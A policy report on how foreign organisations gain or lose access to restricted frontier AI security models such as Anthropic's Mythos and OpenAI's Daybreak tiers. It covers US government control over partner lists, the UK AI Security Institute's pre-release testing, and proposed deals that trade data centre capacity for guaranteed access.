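Anthropic's 30-day data retention rule, which also applies to Mythos by default, could be a bigger obstacle for some foreign members. The company is preparing a system that would run its misuse checks on data stored in the customer's own infrastructure. Until it is ready, approved security customers that are already exempt from the rule can remain exempt.

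### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI launched Daybreak in June 2026. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*, the original package included GPT-5.5-Cyber (a model for security work) and an agent that finds and helps fix flaws in a customer's code. It also included Trusted Access for Cyber, the system for deciding which organisations may use these tools. OpenAI now calls that system Daybreak Access and divides it into two tiers, Blue and Red.

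Daybreak Blue gives approved users GPT-5.6 Sol with safeguards adjusted for security work, according to Morris in *Daybreak Blue and Red Give Defenders New Access to Frontier AI*. Daybreak Red adds specialised models for riskier research. One of them, GPT-5.6-Cyber, handles requests that general models often refuse, such as developing a working attack from a known flaw.

OpenAI has separate Blue application forms for individuals, companies and governments. An employee can start a company's application, but an administrator has to approve and submit it. One approval then covers the API, ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex. Companies can only inquire about Red, and OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* advises most of them to start with Blue.

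Applicants have to provide extra identification and explain their professional reasons for wanting access. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that these checks will not stop all misuse and says the company also relies on its other safeguards. Members may use the tools only for defensive work they are authorised to do, and OpenAI's ordinary usage policies still apply.

| Product | Who can use it | How it differs from the ordinary product |
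|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | Any customer | This is the ordinary product, with safeguards that limit risky work |
| Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 with cyber verification (Anthropic) | Security teams that pass vetting | More advanced hacking abilities |
| Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic) | Vetted security teams and life scientists | Same model as Fable 5.2, with fewer limits |
| Daybreak Blue (OpenAI) | Approved individuals, companies and governments | GPT-5.6 Sol with adjusted safeguards |
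| Daybreak Red (OpenAI) | Organisations approved for riskier research | Adds specialised models such as GPT-5.6-Cyber |

The Daybreak rows describe the tiers as OpenAI introduced them in August. By November, Anthropic was comparing its models with a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6 Cyber.

A firm outside Daybreak may still get some of its benefit through a security supplier. OpenAI lets approved companies such as Cisco and Cloudflare build its cyber tools into their own products. A supplier submits a proposal, and if OpenAI likes it, OpenAI's engineers help build and test the product and its safeguards. A Spanish retailer that buys such a product gets better protection without using the model directly. But the supplier decides what the product can do, and the retailer depends on both the supplier and OpenAI.

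### Why the developers restrict access

Both companies say they limit access mainly to prevent misuse. Defenders and attackers make many of the same requests, so a safeguard that stops an attacker from finding a flaw may also stop the software's owner. On 2 June, Anthropic said it had not yet developed safeguards strong and precise enough for a general release of Mythos-level abilities, and that it knew of no other developer that had. A week later, it released Fable 5 with new safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that less than three months before the release, the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient.

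Restricting a model also protects defenders' head start over attackers. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within six to 12 months of June. Moonshot published the parameters of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which roughly matched Mythos 5 in British tests, after only five months. During those months, organisations outside Glasswing had to use weaker tools.

Anthropic's June announcement does not mention theft of the model, copying of the model through its outputs, or a shortage of chips, though all three could affect who gets access.

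Members use the model over the internet and never hold its parameters, so admitting a Japanese bank does not create another copy that could be stolen. But an intruder in the bank's network might be able to use its account, which is a good reason to check an applicant's security before admitting it.

A rival could also train its own model on a frontier model's answers. Leicht expects developers to limit access for this reason, and a few hundred vetted customers are easier to monitor than millions of anonymous ones.

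In June, Anthropic planned to phase in subscribers' access to Fable 5, a product for the general public, until capacity caught up with demand, according to Quartz. A shortage of chips could also limit how fast the restricted programmes grow, since Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will eventually need the most advanced security tools.

None of these reasons justifies excluding a company simply because it is foreign. A well-defended Dutch grid operator is no more likely to misuse Mythos than a well-defended American one. A developer may find foreign applicants harder to check, and an American court can't easily punish a foreign customer who breaks the rules, but these are reasons to vet foreign companies better rather than ban them.

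### Which foreign organisations got in

Glasswing's first 50 or so partners were mainly American. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026), drawing on a Politico report, says that only a few countries, including Britain, could even evaluate Mythos at first. European Union institutions openly demanded access.

The expansion of 2 June was supposed to add about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. The Financial Times, citing one unnamed person, listed 14 of the countries. Eight were in Europe: Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. The others were Japan, South Korea, India, Australia, New Zealand and Canada. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* reproduces the list.

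The figure of 150 overstates foreign membership. Some of the new organisations were American, though Anthropic did not say how many. Anthropic also made the announcement before all the new members had passed the security checks, so some may not have used Mythos before the Commerce Department cut off foreign access ten days later. Anthropic named none of them. The best-known cases are Korean, including Samsung and SK Telecom, though SK Telecom lost its place before the cut-off.

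| Date in 2026 | What changed | Position of foreign organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Early April | Glasswing started with about 50 partners | Few members |
| 2 June | Anthropic announced about 150 more partners | Could join after passing security checks |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department barred foreign access to Mythos 5 | Lost access |
| 26 June | Mythos 5 returned to more than 100 US companies and institutions | Still excluded |
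| 30 June | The department lifted its controls | Waiting for Anthropic and US officials to agree |
| By late September | Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to US organisations | Excluded from the new model |
| By late November | Anthropic offered Mythos 5.2 through its verification programmes | Apparently able to apply; numbers unknown |

Foreign organisations did not regain access to the programme when the legal controls ended. Axios reported that in early July US officials were still keeping the strongest models from allies, and that some criticised Europe for lacking a robust AI industry. Nearly three months later, Anthropic said a new Mythos model was still available only to American organisations. It said it was working with the government to add domestic and international partners as quickly as possible, much as it had said on 30 June.

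The conditions looked more open by November. Anthropic described Mythos 5.2 as available to "vetted organizations" and no longer specified American ones. It also invited security teams to apply for Mythos 5.1, which it had limited to US organisations in September. These changes suggest that foreign teams could apply again, but Anthropic did not say how many members were foreign. Its list of Mythos announcements includes the return of Mythos 5 to US organisations but not to foreign ones, though some of the June group may have regained access without an announcement.

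### Who decides?

Until the summer, Anthropic and OpenAI chose who joined their programmes, sometimes after talking to officials. On 17 July, CNBC reported that the Trump administration was now dictating which companies could use their new models. Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the partner lists for Glasswing and Daybreak needed government approval under a programme called Gold Eagle (summarised in Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*). The White House replied that participation was "voluntary".

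Both accounts could be true in a narrow sense. The June executive order does not oblige a developer to submit its partner list. But Anthropic had just lost two products to an export control that the Commerce Department could reimpose, and it would have taken a large risk by admitting a company that officials opposed. The report also fits events in late June, when the government approved Mythos 5 for selected American organisations and OpenAI told officials which partners would get GPT-5.6.

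RUSI adds that the developers are weaker because each negotiates alone. With no common standard to cite, a company that has recently fallen out with the Pentagon can hardly refuse a request. A company on good terms with Washington may not want to refuse, because official favour can help it win government contracts.

US agencies have their own interest in who uses these models. Stanciuc reports that Mythos found weaknesses in classified American systems within hours during a government test, and that agencies including the National Security Agency have been testing it for defence and digital espionage. An agency that uses a model to break into foreign networks has some reason to prefer that other countries not use it to fix the same weaknesses. No one has shown that this affected the partner lists, and limiting allies' access for this reason would conflict with Washington's interest in keeping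 them well defended.

The rules are secret. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework for frontier models in early August but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. The think tank is close to the Democratic Party, but others also objected to the secrecy. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued to enforce its request for information about the framework. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes strong demand among American companies for places in the "trusted partner" programme, and confusion about it.

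Conner (2026) also calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal site Lawfare. On 13 October, he listed several unanswered questions about the framework, including which models it covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

"De facto licensing" is a fair description if CNBC's sources were right about the partner lists. But the arrangement is worse for a foreign applicant than an ordinary export licence, which at least involves an application and an official decision. A Canadian power company that fails to get into Glasswing may not learn whether Anthropic or the White House turned it down.

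### The UK institute loses early access, then regains it

Britain set up its AI Security Institute in 2023 to study what advanced models can do and how people might misuse them. Leading developers let it test models before release, but no law requires them to. The institute, the US government and outside organisations tested Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for thousands of hours in total before Anthropic launched the models in June, according to Quartz (2026).

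The arrangement broke down in September, when Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that the company had declined to submit a model. On 24 September, two days after President Trump met the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, in New York, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the institute until US agencies had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) adds that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg.

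A senior US official told Politico that the government wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models. Asked why, the official said "Because they're American companies" and described this as the policy for every new frontier model. That seems to conflict with what happened in June, when the British institute tested two new models before their release. The Americans may have had access first then too, with enough time left for the British tests. If not, the policy was newer than the official suggested.

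Patching American systems first is a reasonable aim, but it justifies a delay of only days or weeks, with a start date for the British tests. Without that date, the institute might receive a model only after American companies had started using it. British ministries and banks would then get the institute's advice late, while attackers could use whatever models they had without waiting for anyone's tests.

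On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped the request, so developers could again share models with the institute before release. Reuters repeated the report but got no immediate reply from the White House, OpenAI or Anthropic, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Two days later, Conner still considered it unclear whether the unpublished framework barred sharing with foreign governments.

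Britain had a better claim to early access than almost any other country. It had a well-funded institute that the developers already trusted, and it had signed memoranda with both companies. Yet a request from a White House office was apparently enough to make Anthropic hold back a model. The institute was asking only to test the models, a much smaller request than letting British agencies or companies use them.

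The European Union has a firmer legal position. RUSI notes that the EU's AI Act gives the European Commission's AI Office powers, under published rules, to demand information about general-purpose models and evaluate them. But developers are reluctant to give a regulator more access than they must. They could also argue that the Act does not cover a model they have never offered in Europe, as would have been the case with Mythos 5.1 in September.

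### What restricted-tier parity would require

Parity in restricted tiers would mean that foreign organisations face the same admission test as comparable American ones. For any tiered access system, RUSI asks who sets the tiers, what the published criteria are, and what those who are excluded can do about it. In late 2026, an applicant abroad could not get a full answer to any of these questions.

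The admission test would have to start with a security standard that applicants can read. A Japanese railway could then improve its defences before applying, and an auditor in Japan could check them. RUSI suggests borrowing established information security principles, such as giving each user only the access they need and setting an end date. Under such rules, a port operator might get 90 days of access to Mythos for ten named employees to examine its own software. Officials who would refuse the operator unlimited access might accept these limited terms.

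Ties to China are harder to define. SK Telecom does very little business in China, and a limit on business there low enough to exclude it would also exclude many large American companies. If officials were worried about its parent, SK Group, the rule would have to cover parent companies and affiliates. That would affect Korean firms more, because many belong to conglomerates. A fairer rule would depend on whether anyone in China could reach the model or influence the staff who use it. A company could comply by keeping those staff and systems separate, which is easier than changing its parent.

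The US government has a case for keeping some of this secret. The classified threshold in the June executive order determines which models need special handling. If officials published it in detail, they might reveal which hacking methods worry them most, and a developer could train a model to score just below it. There is more reason to publish the rules for admitting organisations, because applicants need to know what standard they have to meet. RUSI argues that "trusted partner" is a political label used as if it were a technical one. It accepts that national security may require some secrecy but wants governments to publish at least part of their criteria.

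A rejected applicant would struggle to appeal without knowing who made the decision and why. If a developer turns down an applicant at the US government's request, the developer may not be free to explain why, and the government can say that the choice was the developer's. A parity agreement could require a written answer within a fixed time that states who made the decision and which criterion the applicant failed. If the reason is classified, cleared officials from both governments could review it together.

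The appeal would also have to be quick. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, Mythos 5.1 by late September and Mythos 5.2 by late November. An applicant that won its appeal after six months would have missed two newer models.

RUSI concedes that governments usually impose restrictions faster than standards bodies can develop standards. It proposes that governments and developers first agree on a common vocabulary and publish what triggers a review and what a trusted partner has to do, leaving formal standards for later. Even this would help foreign applicants, who now have to guess what the rules are. But Washington could still treat them unequally, because a published rule can reserve the best models for Americans.

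### Where commercial parity stops

tbreak, a technology site in the United Arab Emirates, described the limit of commercial parity when Anthropic released its 5.1 models. Customers in the Emirates could buy Fable 5.1 on the usual paid plans, but Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only to US organisations. An Emirati firm with a perfect commercial parity clause would have had no complaint about Fable and no right to Mythos.

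Sometimes a model has no public version. For about two months in spring 2026, Glasswing's partners had Mythos Preview, while ordinary customers everywhere had nothing comparable. A commercial clause compares foreign and American customers on the open market, where they were equal during those months because neither could buy the model.

Anthropic may have started another such period. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Customers can keep using the models already on sale, but commercial parity does not entitle foreign firms to newer ones during the pause. If Anthropic supplied newer models to vetted organisations in the meantime, and most of them were American, foreign firms would fall behind without any breach of contract.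 Because the pause depends on better filters, they could not know how long it would last.

The disadvantage shrinks as ordinary models improve. In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 5.5 without safeguards scored higher than Mythos 5.1 at finding known vulnerabilities (81.3 per cent to 78.3) and at simulated cyberattacks (67.6 per cent to 61.7). A foreign security team that got verified access to Opus 5.5 in the autumn may therefore have had a stronger tool than the one Anthropic had recently reserved for Americans. However, verified customers may not get everything the model can do without safeguards.

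If an attacker breaks into a power company while it waits weeks for access, getting access later won't undo the harm. The company's government could ask the developer to name such companies in an agreement, check their security in advance and admit them on the same day as their American counterparts, even when general sales are paused. The developer could promise to process their applications on those terms, but it could admit them only if the US government didn't object.

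## Can a country trade data centres for guaranteed access?

Developers are short of computing power, and a country with spare land and electricity can offer them somewhere to build more. In a compute-for-access deal, the country helps a US developer get a data centre built, and the developer promises the country's users an access guarantee or parity. Anton Leicht has made the most detailed case for such deals, and Forethought also recommends them. By early December 2026, no country appeared to have signed one.

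### How the bargain would work

The country offers a site, electricity and fast permits, and the developer gets more capacity than it could build at home in the same time. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that developers also have political reasons to build abroad. Americans increasingly oppose data centres near their homes, and a company with all its chips in one country depends on that country's politics. Forethought adds that capacity abroad would strengthen developers in disputes with the US government.

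In return, the developer signs a contract to supply the host country's businesses and consumers with the models it sells to Americans. The host can enforce the contract because it controls the electricity. Leicht points out in *Cut Off* that a developer that broke the contract would have spent its money on a data centre without power.

That threat puts pressure on Washington only indirectly, through the company. If the US government planned to keep a model from foreigners, the developer would have a reason to lobby for an exemption for countries where it has data centres. Without one, it would break its contracts and might lose the capacity. Leicht expects Nvidia and other developers to join the lobbying, which would help a company on poor terms with the administration. He thinks narrow exemptions for allies are common enough that a modest incentive could win one.

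Leicht's interviewer, Tom Reed, doubted that developers would have much influence once officials considered a model dangerous. Events in 2026 partly support both men. Anthropic won back worldwide sales of Fable 5, but in September its newest Mythos model was still closed to foreign organisations. Leicht accepts that data centres give a country less influence over access to restricted models, for which it would mainly have to show that its companies meet American security standards.

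He would rather countries dealt with developers than with the US government, which can bring unrelated disputes into an agreement. For example, it brought up food standards in talks on Britain's Tech Prosperity Deal.

### Can allies build fast enough?

Leicht thinks a country could probably win parity by offering "something like a gigawatt built in something like one to two years". A gigawatt is the output of a typical nuclear power station. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy note in *The Compute Coalition* (2026) that the largest AI cluster Epoch AI was tracking in March 2026 was also estimated at a gigawatt. A country making this offer would therefore have to match one of the world's largest sites within about two years.

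Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated how long it takes to get a much smaller, 100-megawatt data centre running in each of ten countries. They also collected reported waiting times for grid connections.

| Country | Months from approval to first operation | Wait for a grid connection |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 22 | Not given |
| United States | 24 | 1–3 years, but up to 7 in northern Virginia |
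| Australia, Canada, Finland, France | Mostly 24–36 | More than 2 years in Queensland |
| United Kingdom | 34 | 5–7 years |
| South Korea | 40 | Not given |
| Germany | 42 | Up to 7 years |
| Japan | Not modelled | More than 5 years in the region around Tokyo |
| Netherlands | Not modelled | Up to 10 years |

Some build times are shorter than the grid queues because each averages two cases, one of which has the site running on its own gas turbines until it is connected to the grid. The estimates leave out early planning and the year or so it takes a site to reach full capacity, so a British project would take nearly four years to reach 100 megawatts, a tenth of what Leicht has in mind. Phillips-Robins and colleagues have only low to moderate confidence in their figures for countries other than the United States, though they think the ranking is meaningful.

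Bigger sites do not always take longer to bring online. In Indiana, Amazon and Anthropic had nearly 500 megawatts running within 18 months. But it is hard to rely on gas turbines for a whole gigawatt, so an ally would eventually need a grid connection.

Norway has cheap hydropower and a cool climate, but its queue for grid connections is full. Nscale, a London company that builds AI data centres, wants up to a gigawatt of power at Hemnes, in the north. *Nscale vil bygge gigawatt-datasenter i Helgeland* (Valle, 2026) reports that other applicants would have to drop out first. Nscale's site at Glomfjord was running six months late in October, according to *Nscale’s Active Contract Value Trails Contract Total as Norway Site Slips* (EconoTimes, 2026).

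A government that can shorten these waits has something valuable to offer. In the model, a year's delay costs the owner of a 100-megawatt site in the United States about $543 million over the site's life, compared with $441 million if electricity prices double. Phillips-Robins and colleagues say the finances of gigawatt sites are similar, so a year saved on one might be worth $5.4 billion. Faster approvals cost a treasury little, although a rushed review can miss environmental harm. France promises almost immediate connections at four sites near power stations, and Britain hopes its AI Growth Zones will cut the wait by up to five years.

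Developers also accept smaller sites if they can have them sooner. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI were looking for sites of 20 to 30 megawatts, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI pursue smaller AI data center deals* (Santos, 2026). Many more countries could offer a site this small, but a developer could easily replace it, so the host would have little bargaining power.

### What each side would lose

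Nscale's new 1.35-gigawatt campus project in West Virginia will cost an estimated $69 billion, according to InternetUA's *Anthropic уклала рекордну угоду на $45 млрд для дата-центрів штучного інтелекту* (2026). That is about $51 billion per gigawatt, close to the figure implied by Leicht's budget for a joint frontier project. The estimate may include the gas power station next to the campus.

Anthropic has agreed to pay Nscale $45 billion over six years for capacity there, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale*. Kobie (2026), in *Reports*, puts that capacity at 460 megawatts. The rent is therefore $7.5 billion a year, or about $16 billion a year per gigawatt.

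Suppose a host has a privately funded gigawatt site at these prices, and its own users need a fifth of the capacity. Chips are scarce, and the developer is tempted to drop those users and serve Americans instead. Dropping them would free capacity worth about $3.3 billion a year but risk losing a site worth $16 billion a year, so the host would be well protected against this kind of commercial decision.

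A host country would have much less protection against a US order to cut off access, because the developer would have to comply. Cutting power to the data centres would punish the company for obeying the law and would not bring the models back. The host would also lose tax revenue and probably the trust of other investors. The threat is useful mainly before an order is issued, because it gives the developer a reason to lobby Washington against one.

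The host's loss depends on the frontier premium. Suppose an economy produces $4 trillion a year, roughly as much as Britain's, and access to frontier models raises output by 0.1 per cent more than the best fallback would. Losing access would then cost $4 billion a year, a quarter of the rent on the site. At 0.4 per cent, the two sides' losses would be about equal, and above that the host would have more to lose. These percentages are invented, and better models would also earn the developer more from each chip. But a host would find it hardest to hold out in Carnegie's Chokepoint World, where the premium is largest.

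Leicht's argument also assumes that whoever breaks the promise will bear the loss on the building, but developers often rent. For example, two investors, Macquarie of Australia and GIC of Singapore, will pay for and own a group of new American data centres for Anthropic (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them*). If a host country cut the power to a site financed this way, the investors would be left with the building, and Anthropic might be able to stop paying rent. The host would need a clause that kept the developer liable for the rent if the developer's breach caused the shutdown.

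Much of the investment can also be moved out of the country. Chips and other computer equipment make up 70 to 80 per cent of the cost of a data centre, so only $10 billion to $15 billion of the $51 billion would be in buildings, cooling and electrical systems. Chips also lose value quickly, so if the owner replaces them every four years, as Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume, a developer could leave at little cost just before a replacement. A host could deal with this by requiring the developer to renew its promise of access before installing new chips.

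A one-gigawatt site will matter less over time. Epoch AI expects AI data centres to use more than 100 gigawatts worldwide by 2030, so such a site would be less than 1 per cent of the total. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think a country or bloc could do serious damage by switching off even a single-digit percentage of the world's AI data-centre capacity. Few middle powers could reach that share alone, but several could together if they agreed to respond jointly to a breach.

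### If the host pays for the building

The positions reverse if the host's taxpayers provide the $51 billion. The developer becomes a tenant with little of its own money at stake, while the host has a building it needs to keep full.

| Event | A US company or its investors paid | The host government paid |
|---|---|---|
| The developer withdraws its models but keeps using the site | The host loses access and can threaten to cut the power | The host loses access, and cutting the power would idle its own property |
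| The host cuts the power | The owner loses about $1.4 billion a month in rent, and the developer loses capacity | The government loses the rent, and the developer loses capacity |
| The developer leaves altogether | The owner has to find a new tenant | The government has to find a new tenant |

Public ownership would weaken the government's threat but give it a better fallback. After a breach, the government would own many scarce chips, which it could rent to another company or use to run open-weight models.

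The European Union could face this choice with its planned AI Gigafactories, up to five publicly supported data centres with about 100,000 chips each. OpenAI has expressed interest in joining the consortiums that would build them. If a US developer became a main tenant and then left, European public bodies would share the loss. By June 2026, more than a year after the EU announced the programme, construction had not begun.

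Smaller subsidies weaken the host's bargaining position less, especially if it pays them gradually. Leicht suggests offering cheap electricity. At the American price in Carnegie's model, 7.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, a gigawatt of constant demand costs about $660 million a year. A country whose electricity cost three times as much would have to spend about $1.3 billion a year on subsidies to match the American price. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think such subsidies would probably be a waste of money, because a data centre that can get power at all should be profitable without help. But a government can stop a monthly subsidy as soon as the developer breaks its promise, whereas it may never recover a construction grant.

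### What Stargate Norway and Stargate UK promised

Leicht said in July 2026 that no data centre deal yet guaranteed access to models. He explained that Norway's project was negotiated before the need for such guarantees became acute, and that the United Arab Emirates had struggled even to get permission to import chips. He expected later deals to include guarantees. No deal announced since then appears to include one, although developers and data centre companies keep most of their contracts private.

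OpenAI, Nscale and the Norwegian industrial group Aker announced Stargate Norway in July 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate Norway* describes a 230-megawatt site at Narvik that might later grow by 290 megawatts, with a target of 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026. Nscale and Aker would each own half of it, and OpenAI would be one of the first customers.

Aker and Nscale said they would work to give Norwegian start-ups and researchers priority access to computing capacity, and would offer any surplus to users elsewhere in northern Europe. This priority applied only to chips. A Norwegian company could use them to run an open-weight model, but it gained no right to use OpenAI's next release.

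OpenAI never signed an agreement with Nscale for the Stargate Norway site. It said it would rent capacity through Microsoft instead, which was cheaper, according to Techzine's *OpenAI scales back Stargate in Europe; Microsoft fills the gap*. Microsoft already had a $6.2 billion commitment at the site and agreed in April 2026 to rent another 30,000 chips, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026). IT Pro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?* reports that the new rental starts in 2027.

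Construction has continued. By September, the building firm Hent had contracts for three buildings with a combined 100 megawatts and planned to finish them in 2027, according to *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik* (Fenstad, 2026). But the site would now give the Norwegian government little influence over OpenAI. Cutting the power would first hurt Nscale, its Norwegian investors and Microsoft.

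Stargate UK was much smaller. OpenAI said in *Introducing Stargate UK* (2025) that it would "explore" renting up to 8,000 chips in early 2026, and perhaps 31,000 later. Its partners were Nvidia and Nscale, and the sites were to include Cobalt Park in north-east England. For a separate project at Loughton, near London, Nscale planned to run 23,040 chips on 50 megawatts. At the same power per chip, Stargate UK would have needed about 17 megawatts at first and 67 later, far below Leicht's gigawatt.

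OpenAI said the project would let its models run on British computers for public services, finance, research and national security. The statement did not specify which models customers would get or for how long.

OpenAI paused Stargate UK on 9 April 2026 and gave no date for resuming. It said it would go ahead when conditions "such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026). The regulation at issue was Britain's copyright rules for AI, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026).

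The complaint about energy is plausible. Industrial electricity costs about three times as much in Britain as in the United States. In Carnegie's model, tripling the American price would cost the owner of a 100-megawatt site about $880 million over the site's life, as much as an 18-month delay. But OpenAI was also cutting its spending plans before a stock market listing, so it might have paused the project anyway.

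Britain then lost another large customer when Microsoft withdrew in October 2026 from a 2025 agreement to rent capacity at Loughton, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Pulls Out of UK Data Centre Deal, Setback for AI Ambitions* (2026). Ingham (2026), in *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre*, reports that the site's grid connection had been delayed to the 2030s. Nscale says it still intends to build there. Although Nscale is British, its $45 billion contract with Anthropic gives Britain no equivalent influence, because the chips and electricity will be in West Virginia.

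### Australia's case for training models at home

Australian officials instead proposed to a parliamentary inquiry on 18 September 2026 that companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI train frontier models in Australia, so that the government would gain "access and influence", according to Information Age's *'Matter of urgency': Govt wants frontier AI training in Australia* (2026).

Leicht's bargain relies on a contract, but the Australian officials expected most of their influence to come from having the companies within Australia's legal reach. Abigail Bradshaw heads the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency. She suggested Australia could force developers to let the government test new models early and propose safety improvements. Her agency was learning about misbehaving AI agents largely from the press and voluntary conversations. Cameron Gifford, of the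 prime minister's department, said police would find it easier to talk to companies about life-threatening misuse if those companies trained models in Australia.

The officials argued for both training and hosting, but hosting fits Leicht's bargain better because it creates a continuing service that Australian users depend on and the developer earns money from. A training run is temporary and serves no customers. The government could inspect it and set conditions, but the developer could then take the finished model home and train the next one elsewhere.

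Bradshaw's main practical worry was also about hosting. Her agency already had access to the most advanced models, but only through a digital connection to the United States. Chris Crozier, the defence department's chief AI and information officer, wanted the computers, software, data and decisions in Australia. He said the military could not depend on an offshore system that someone could switch off after "a bad day". Information Age reports no request for guaranteed supply or parity for Australian businesses.

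Phillips-Robins and colleagues found no major AI chip cluster publicly known to be operating in Australia, and they expect its planned gigawatt-scale sites to match, at best, what the leaders built years earlier. A developer would probably want to train its newest models on its largest cluster, so Australia might find it easier to attract hosting than training.

Copyright is the other obstacle. Australian law prevents the big developers from training models in the country on Australian material, which Jenna Priestley of the Attorney-General's Department called the developers' "key concern". The government is considering a change that would allow this training if companies signed payment deals with a substantial number of rights holders. Many writers and artists think the current law is adequate and want developers to sign deals with all rights holders.

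Priestley argued that local training could help rights holders, who now have little control over how foreign companies use their work and receive little payment. If the training took place in Australia, the government could set the terms. This argument is reasonable as long as developers choose to train there. But a change in the law would benefit developers whether or not they gave Australia access to their models, so the government would do better to negotiate access before changing the law.

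It could also pursue hosting separately, since the Australian dispute concerns training. But this might not satisfy developers. OpenAI reportedly cited copyright when it paused Stargate UK, which was meant to run existing models.

### Does local hosting protect a model from a US order?

A data centre in Sydney or Narvik would have made no difference in June, because the directive bound Anthropic wherever its models ran.

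Local hosting might even give the Commerce Department a stronger legal case for restricting access. A developer that installs a model in Australia sends its parameters across a border, which is much closer to an ordinary export of technology than remote use is. The department could also leave existing copies alone and block the export of newer models.

The host could try to keep a local copy of the model running against the developer's wishes by seizing the data centre, but the developer might already have locked or erased the model remotely. Even a working copy would gradually fall behind because, as Phillips-Robins and colleagues note, a hosted system needs regular updates from its provider.

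To meet Crozier's requirements, the developer would probably have to put a copy of its model on a network it could not reach, run by Australians who were not bound by US orders. Developers would worry about theft. Leicht warns that many countries have not begun to think about securing data centres well enough to hold a frontier model's parameters. The US government would probably also want to approve the transfer. A developer might agree to this for a small military system, but would be unlikely to do so for a service used by millions of consumers.

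Local hosting helps most users by keeping a service running if an undersea cable fails. It also helps companies that have to process data within the country. It can prevent throttling too if the contract reserves part of the site's capacity for local users, since the developer could not then move that capacity to Americans during a shortage.

During the interruption in June, a defence ministry could have kept working with a copy of the model outside the developer's control. The interruption was too short for the copy to become badly outdated without updates.

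## What can governments offer Washington, and what does it ask of them?

A developer can promise a foreign country only what the US government lets it supply, so a country that wants dependable access eventually has to deal with Washington too. American officials want to keep dangerous abilities from adversaries, but they also want the world to buy American AI, and some want concessions in return. These aims often conflict, which helps explain why US policy changed so often in 2025 and 2026.

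### Why Washington restricts, sells and bargains

Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, defended the June directive by telling Seth (2026), in *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep*, that the administration wanted to prevent cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, including that of allies. That aim justifies a delay for security checks, but it hardly explains denying allied banks and power companies access for months after American ones got it.

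Helberg also made the commercial case at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, where he said the United States had to make American-led systems "the global default". Foreign customers help pay for developers' research, and a ministry that builds its systems around an American model is less likely to buy a Chinese one later.

The June directive undermined this case. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models*, compares the directive with Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks about American surveillance, which came while Kerry was acting commerce secretary. President Obama reassured Americans that the programme did not apply to US citizens, which alarmed people in other countries. Foreign customers began looking for other suppliers, and the EU's highest court has since struck down two agreements on sending data to the United States. In 2026, foreign customers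 could turn to Chinese open-weight models. Saif Khan, a former Commerce Department official, expected much of the world to prefer these "at least on the margin", according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026).

A great power can also treat AI as a strategic trade resource. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* describes deals in which middle powers get AI from only one side and provide natural resources or manufacturing capacity in return. Such deals work only if partners believe that Washington might refuse them AI and that it will keep supplying them once they agree. A sudden cut-off makes partners take the threat of refusal more seriously, but it also makes them doubt that supply will last.

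### From country tiers to individual deals

The Biden administration's AI diffusion rule of January 2025 sorted countries into three tiers (Jenner & Block, *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*).

| Tier | Countries | Advanced chips | Parameters of the most capable closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 US allies, including Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom | Almost no limits | Only companies based in Tier 1 could store them, in secure data centres |
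| 2 | Most of the rest of the world | Caps, which could rise with better security or a deal between governments | As in Tier 1 |
| 3 | Countries under arms embargoes, including China and Russia | No exports | No exports |

The rule did not stop a bank in a Tier 2 country from using an American model over the internet, but it gave close allies a published status, which they have not had since.

In April 2025, seven Republican senators warned that the rule would drive buyers towards "unregulated, cheap" Chinese substitutes. The Trump administration announced in May that it would repeal the rule and stop enforcing it, but a year later it had not completed the repeal. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found on 12 May 2026 that Commerce should have sent Congress its decision not to enforce the rule. The law firm Pillsbury concludes that the rule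 remained legally in force, so exporters still had to consider it.

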